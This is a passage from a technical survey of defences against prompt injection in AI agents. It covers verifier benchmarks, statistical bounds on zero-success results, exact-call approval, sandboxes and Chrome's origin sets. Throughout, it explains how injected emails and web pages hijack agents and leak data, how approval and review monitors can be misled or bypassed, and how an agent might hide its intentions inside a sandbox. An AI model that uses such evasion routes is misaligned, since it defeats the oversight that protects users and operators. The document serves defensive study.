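AttriGuard ran at a stricter setting in this test than in the main tests. The adaptive figures, including the 6.6%, come from level 3 rewriting, while the 67.4% of ordinary tasks completed comes from level 2, so the two percentages are not results for the same configuration. In the small test with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed only about one fewer task at level 3 than at level 2. But there is no published adaptive result for level 2, and no utility figure for Gemini at level 3, the level that resisted the attacks.

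A defence can make an agent harder to hijack by stopping it from working, so tests also need to measure utility. *PIPETTE* calls for measuring how often attacks succeed and how many users' tasks the agent completes, both under attack and when nobody attacks. With PIGuard, for example, the static attack that poses as an important message succeeded just 1.4% of the time, but the agent completed only 10.4% of users' tasks under that attack, compared with 31.3% without a defence. He and colleagues do not report utility under adaptive attack for any of the defences, so AttriGuard may have protected some users by preventing their tasks from finishing.

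### Attacks that the developer hasn't seen

Once developers have used an attack to improve a verifier, they can't use it to measure how well the verifier handles new attacks. They need a second set of attacks that nobody involved in the improvements has seen.

Apollo Research's pilot on auto mode followed this pattern. Its attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Anthropic used one set to improve the classifier, and Apollo held back another.

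On the second set, the new version caught about half of the old one's misses and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. If the old miss rate was $m$, the new one is

$$m' = 0.5\,m + 0.02\,(1-m).$$

Setting $m$ to 12%, the old miss rate over both sets, gives 7.8%, which is close to the new rate of 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks was therefore probably not much smaller than the overall improvement.

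By the same formula, the new version would miss more attacks than the old classifier in any category where the old one missed less than about 4%, if the same two rates applied there. A developer who hardens a verifier should check the categories it already handled well, because the average can improve while one of them gets worse.

Apollo's attacks tested the classifier without anyone having to hijack an agent first, so the 7% is a miss rate. It can't be compared with AttriGuard's 6.6%, which counts attacks that succeeded against the whole system. Anthropic says that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that the 7% isn't an estimate for real traffic. It doesn't say how much Apollo knew about the classifier or how many attempts Apollo made. It also doesn't report a new round of attacks designed against the improved version, which is what an attacker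 would try next.

Held-out attacks should also differ from the shared ones in more than wording. *PIPETTE* describes an experiment with PISmith and RL-Hammer, two systems that learn to write injections. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks succeeded 68.75% of the time during training and RL-Hammer's 33.39%. The researchers then trained two copies of the model, each to resist one system's attacks. The copy trained on PISmith's more successful attacks was weaker. The strongest of three unseen attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

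*PIPETTE* attributes this partly to a lack of variety. Both systems tended to find one strategy that worked and rephrase it, and training on thousands of versions of one trick may fix only one weakness. This experiment trained agents, but a verifier could have the same problem. If the held-out set contains more versions of a trick from the shared set, a good score shows only that the fix covers that trick. Testers can avoid this by grouping attacks by strategy and holding back whole groups.

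### What a result of zero can show

A defence can record zero successful attacks because the attacks would have failed without it. In their Progent study, Narisetty and colleagues found no successful attacks on AgentDojo's office tasks, with or without the defence. They checked how the agent handled the planted instructions and found that it read them but ignored them. They also asked the agent directly to carry out each of the attacker's six goals, and it could manage only three. Attacks aimed at the other three would have failed whatever the verifier did. Both checks take little effort, and any tester who gets a zero should run them.

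More impressively, in a Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each resisted all 720 attempts in auto mode.

The true success rate could still be above zero. If each of $n$ independent trials succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

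The answer depends on what counts as a trial:

| Trial | Number per model | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 720 | 0.42% |
| One scenario, attempted ten times | 72 | 4.1% |

The smaller bound is valid only if ten attempts on one scenario provide as much information as single attempts on ten different scenarios. They rarely do, since a model that ignores a planted text once will probably ignore it again. The 4.1% figure doesn't depend on this assumption, and it means that an attacker with ten attempts might still succeed in up to about one in 25 scenarios of the same kind. Combining the results from all three models gives 2,160 attempts but no new scenarios.

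Even the 4.1% figure applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to any of the tested models. Anthropic doesn't describe adapting them to auto mode either, so this was a static test of auto mode.

The zero result also gives little evidence about auto mode itself. It mostly reflects the Claude models' own resistance to the attacks, since only 0.09% of attempts, or about two in 2,160, succeeded without auto mode's safeguards. If auto mode had received two attacks that would otherwise have worked and stopped both, its miss rate could still be as high as 78% at the same level of confidence.

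The same test is more informative about Codex because its agent was easier to hijack. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19.03% of attempts (137 of 720) succeeded in full-access mode and 5.83% (42 of 720) succeeded with Auto-review. The restrictions and the reviewer together prevented about 69% of the attacks that would have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results came out, so the figure may already have been out of date. The test also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in either company's own browser extension.

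A 0% attack success rate in one environment may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but when the same model used a graphical interface, attacks succeeded in most cases within 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate over 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, with an upper bound by scenario of 2.3%. On a broader benchmark in the same article, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts.

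Testers should first collect attacks that succeed without the verifier, because otherwise they can't learn anything about it from a result of zero successful attacks. If 29 independent attacks of this kind reach the verifier and it blocks them all, its miss rate on similar attacks is below 10% with 95% confidence. If the agent's model resists too many attacks for testers to collect 29, they can substitute a weaker model or write the harmful requests themselves, as long as they report the result as the verifier's miss rate, not the product's attack success rate.

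## Making sure that what was approved is what runs

Even a verifier that does well in such tests judges only a description of an action, whose effect also depends on its arguments, the state of the machine and what the agent did earlier. In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, a user asks an agent to remove a project's build files and recompile it. The agent proposes "make clean && make", which runs commands stored in the project's Makefile. The clean step deletes only the build folder in one copy of the project, but deletes the source code and the repository's history in another. A verifier that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

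### Approving a tool or approving a call

An approval can also cover more than the user meant. Suppose the email assistant has to ask before it sends anything. The user approves a reply to the first message, and the software records that the mail tool may run once. But the fifth message, which asks for the salary file, is already in the assistant's context. If the assistant follows that request before sending the reply, the software allows the salary email under the user's approval, then blocks the reply because the approval has already been used.

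*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses this kind of failure in a formal model, with every proof checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. The model compares the real agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same approval rules but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. Two runs leak a difference in the user's private data if the attacker sends the same messages in both but observes different things. The real agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent can leak every difference that the real agent leaks.

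This standard allows disclosures that are part of the task. If the user told the assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker can get the calendar by requesting one, so an injection that obtains it leaks nothing new. Approving a tool does not meet the standard, because the reference agent never sends the private data.

Approving the exact call passes it. The software stores the approved arguments $a$ and compares them with the arguments $x$ of the next request to send:

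$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow, then erase } a & \text{if } x = a, \\ \text{deny, and keep } a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An injected request now gets through only if it would send the very reply that the user approved. Dongol proves that the attacker then receives each approved reply once and nothing else, whatever arguments the injections use. The proof depends on these conditions:

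- A trusted program fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted content.
- Every tool call and every read of outside content goes through the software that enforces approvals, one at a time.
- The attacker can't write the approvals or see refusals.
- Each injection makes a single call to the mail tool.
- The moments at which the model obeys don't depend on the private data or on earlier refusals, and the model doesn't go on obeying for ever.

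The first condition excludes agents such as Claude Code and Codex, whose models choose each call as they go. Their developers can still use the rule, but the proof doesn't cover these agents.

The result also covers only the contents and order of the messages, not their timing. If an injected reply matches the approved one, it goes out a step earlier than the planned reply would, so an attacker who can time the replies learns whether they matched. In Dongol's example, this reveals only whether the private data equal the approved reply. But an injection in this model can compute its arguments from everything in the agent's memory, so an attacker could presumably use each approved email to answer some other yes-or-no question about the data.

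The proof also treats the approved reply as trusted text, which is a bigger problem in practice. In the invoice attack, the assistant writes the draft after reading the attacker's message. If the user approves a draft containing the false account number, exact approval guarantees that the customer receives that number.

*Agenra* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for its own authorisation language. Each permit matches one operation with its exact arguments and allows at most one call, and even a failed call uses up its permit. This rule is sensible for email, since a mail tool can report an error after sending the message.

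Deployed systems often approve something broader than the literal command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that LangChain's interrupt function and ChatGPT Actions, among others, tie an approval to the tool. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten systems for running agents. The action could be changed between approval and execution in four of the eight systems where they could measure this.

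One proposed design puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, on a machine the agent can't reach. The gateway stores the call and writes the approval card from the call's actual arguments. The user's phone signs a fingerprint of the call, and the gateway runs only the stored version. In scripted trials and replays of AgentDojo attacks, this design stopped every attempt to swap the call or reuse an approval.

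The card matters too, because an approver who relies on the agent's summary may approve something different from what will run. When 15 language models acted as approvers, showing them the gateway's card raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how carefully a tired user would read the card.

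### Standing permission

Many users give the agent standing permission instead of approving every command separately. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python with any arguments, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data.

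The 5% and 43% may be shares of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote an effectively unlimited one. They may instead be shares of users with a rule, in which case about half of those users did, or 24% of all users. Either way, effectively unlimited rules are common, and the share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

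OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of employees let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with its safeguards off.

Auto mode suspends broad permission rules because they take effect before the classifier does. A rule that allows every Python command would let the commands most able to do damage bypass the classifier. Auto mode also suspends rules that allow blanket shell access or package managers' "run" commands, but it keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. The settings file doesn't change, so the broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic calls this a best-effort measure and says any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete. For example, Anthropic doesn't mention "make",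 which can run whatever the Makefile contains.

An approval can cover more than one exact call but less than a whole tool. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li (2026) notes that a user who always allows a file-reading tool for source code has also allowed it to read credentials. Li's system, ConLeash, turns each decision into a rule with a boundary. Calls inside the boundary run, and ConLeash asks the user again about any call that crosses it. In a study with 16 participants, people adopted these scoped permissions 3.5 times as often as tool-wide ones, and 15 preferred the system. The study was small, but it suggests that some people write broad rules because the software offers nothing better.

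### Working out what a command will do

Auto mode's classifier has instructions to judge the real effect of an action, however the agent words the command. The classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, so a deletion at the end still counts when the first command is harmless. If the agent writes a program that assembles a shell command from pieces, the classifier has to work out the full command before the program runs. When the text is not enough, the software adds the facts about upload destinations and unsaved work that Anthropic introduced after Apollo's tests.

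These methods don't help when a command runs a program that was already in the project, because the classifier never reads that program's text. Caper, the system proposed in *Shall We Approve?*, judges a command by first running it in a copy of the agent's container with the network off. It records file changes, credential reads and attempted network connections. The raw record is typically 62.5 KB and much of it is irrelevant, so Caper condenses it to about 0.9 KB for the approver.

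The researchers tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 development tasks that can go wrong, and on 102 tasks of their own in which a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each of the 102 with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval method | Harm, SABER | Harm, hidden-tool tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | not applicable |
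| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, since only the approval step differs. Auto mode did badly on the hidden-tool tasks, but the researchers designed those tasks so that any verifier limited to the text would do badly. They also ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures don't measure the version that Anthropic deploys.

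Reading the text more strictly would not have solved the problem. Without the record of effects, Caper's approver reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it predicted the effects from the command and the files it refers to, it reduced harm to 3.9% but still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the record, it blocked one of the 102 twins.

Running the command first works because software can restore a container. Caper turns the network off and reports attempted connections instead, because a sent email can't be taken back. A program might also behave well during the trial and do harm later, for instance on a certain date. Neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to Caper.

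### Changes between the check and the action

A verifier can judge an action's effect correctly, but that judgment may be out of date by the time the action runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies it in browser agents, where the page can change after the agent picks a button and before it clicks, so the click has a different effect. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), that work found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

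One remedy is to shorten the time between checking something and acting on it. The 2025 paper *Mind the Gap*, unrelated to the similarly named study of refusals, merges the tool that checks with the tool that acts, so the agent can't pause between them. It also halts sequences of tool calls that a model has marked as risky. Together with rewritten prompts, these measures reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable gap between check and action from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

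Caper avoids the gap for local files because it never runs the command a second time. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the state the approver has just judged. For a payment or an email, the closest equivalent is Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, which runs the stored call. This keeps the arguments the same, but the account at the other end can still change.

### Steps that are harmless one at a time

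Suppose a user forbids the agent from sharing customer data outside the company. The agent exports a customer table to a local folder, which the user allows. Later it uploads that folder to a supplier's site, where the user has let it send files before. Each approval makes sense on its own, but the two steps together do what the user forbade.

Dongol's analysis gives a simple example of this. An agent that has read an account number is safe if it can only read email or only fetch web pages. With both tools, it can leak the number, because an email can contain an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. A developer who tests the tools separately would approve both.

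Auto mode's classifier receives the agent's earlier tool requests, so it could detect some sequences, but it doesn't receive the tool results showing that the folder contains customer data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes keeping a ledger, in which trusted software tracks where data came from. The approval request then shows what the pending action would complete. For the upload, the user would read that the folder contains the customer table exported an hour ago. The paper reports that the monitor sharply reduced harmful effects when it could block actions. The ledger's reliability depends on tracking data through every copy and conversion.

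### Limits that hold when a verifier errs

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode relies on classifiers and therefore "does not eliminate risk". Other protections don't depend on judging requests correctly. For example, the user of the email assistant asked for summaries and drafts, so the assistant never needs to send anything. The software can remove the sending tool before the assistant opens the first message. The assistant then can't send the salary file, however persuasive the fifth message is.

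Dongol calls this a fence and proves that it works for any plan, under much the same conditions as exact approval. The software must withdraw every tool that an injection could call no later than the first read of untrusted content, because the injection could act in any gap between the read and the withdrawal. It must not give the tools back while that content is still in the model's context. A fence that withdraws the sending tool prevents an assistant from answering its mail, and it doesn't stop the assistant from saving a false account number in a draft.

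#### Sandboxes and restricted networks

Coding agents need to run commands, so their developers limit what those commands can reach. Codex's sandbox blocks network access by default, and Claude Code's allows connections only to approved domains. If a verifier wrongly allows an upload, the sandbox still blocks the connection to an unapproved site. An attacker could still get data out through an approved domain if they can read what the agent posts there.

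Sandboxes get in the way of ordinary work. Anthropic describes them as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues say the restrictions in Codex often made long background sessions impossible, because even a trivial network request had to wait for the user. Some users responded by switching to full access, which protects them less than a looser sandbox would.

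#### Chrome's origin sets

A browser agent needs the network, so Chrome limits which websites it can use for each task. Parker describes two sets of origins (an origin is roughly one website). The agent may read pages from the first set, and may read, click and type on pages from the second. If a shopping page contains an advert from an origin outside both sets, the browser doesn't show the advert to the model. This also limits leaks, because the agent can pass data only to sites in the second set.

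A gating function decides which origins belong to the task. It doesn't read web content, but for new sites it uses a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a model that can be wrong. The browser then strictly enforces the sets a model has chosen. When Parker described the design in December 2025, Google had built only a simpler version that tracked the second set, because it wanted to see how much the limits would disrupt users' tasks.

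Chrome also has a fixed check on web addresses that the model writes. A hijacked agent could leak private data, such as an account number, by putting it in the address of a page it requests from the attacker's site. Chrome therefore allows only known, public addresses, which wouldn't include one made up to contain that data.

Even a fixed list of allowed addresses can leak a little information. In one of Dongol's cases, the agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter's address. An injection tells it to fetch the newsletter if a secret equals 0 and a forbidden address otherwise. Anyone who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the secret is 0. This reveals far less than a whole account number, but an attacker who could repeat the attack might learn more.

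Origin sets don't help when the attack and the damage are on the same site. If the user asks the agent to buy from a shop, that shop has to be in the second set, and a hostile product review there can still steer the agent to the wrong item. Before a purchase, Chrome's agent tries to pause for the user's permission or asks the user to finish the step, which brings back the weaknesses of human checks.

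#### Inside the sandbox

An agent can still do harm inside a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review never sees actions inside the sandbox, so a model that hides its intentions could act there unobserved, or send the reviewer a request that looks innocent. They add that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead it into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect reviewers of this kind ever to give firm guarantees.

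The Caper paper leaves Codex out of its comparison for the same reason. Most of the harm in its benchmarks happens inside the project folder, where Auto-review would never have run. A team that uses this arrangement should keep a recent copy of the folder somewhere the agent can't write, because neither the sandbox nor the reviewer will stop the agent from deleting its contents.
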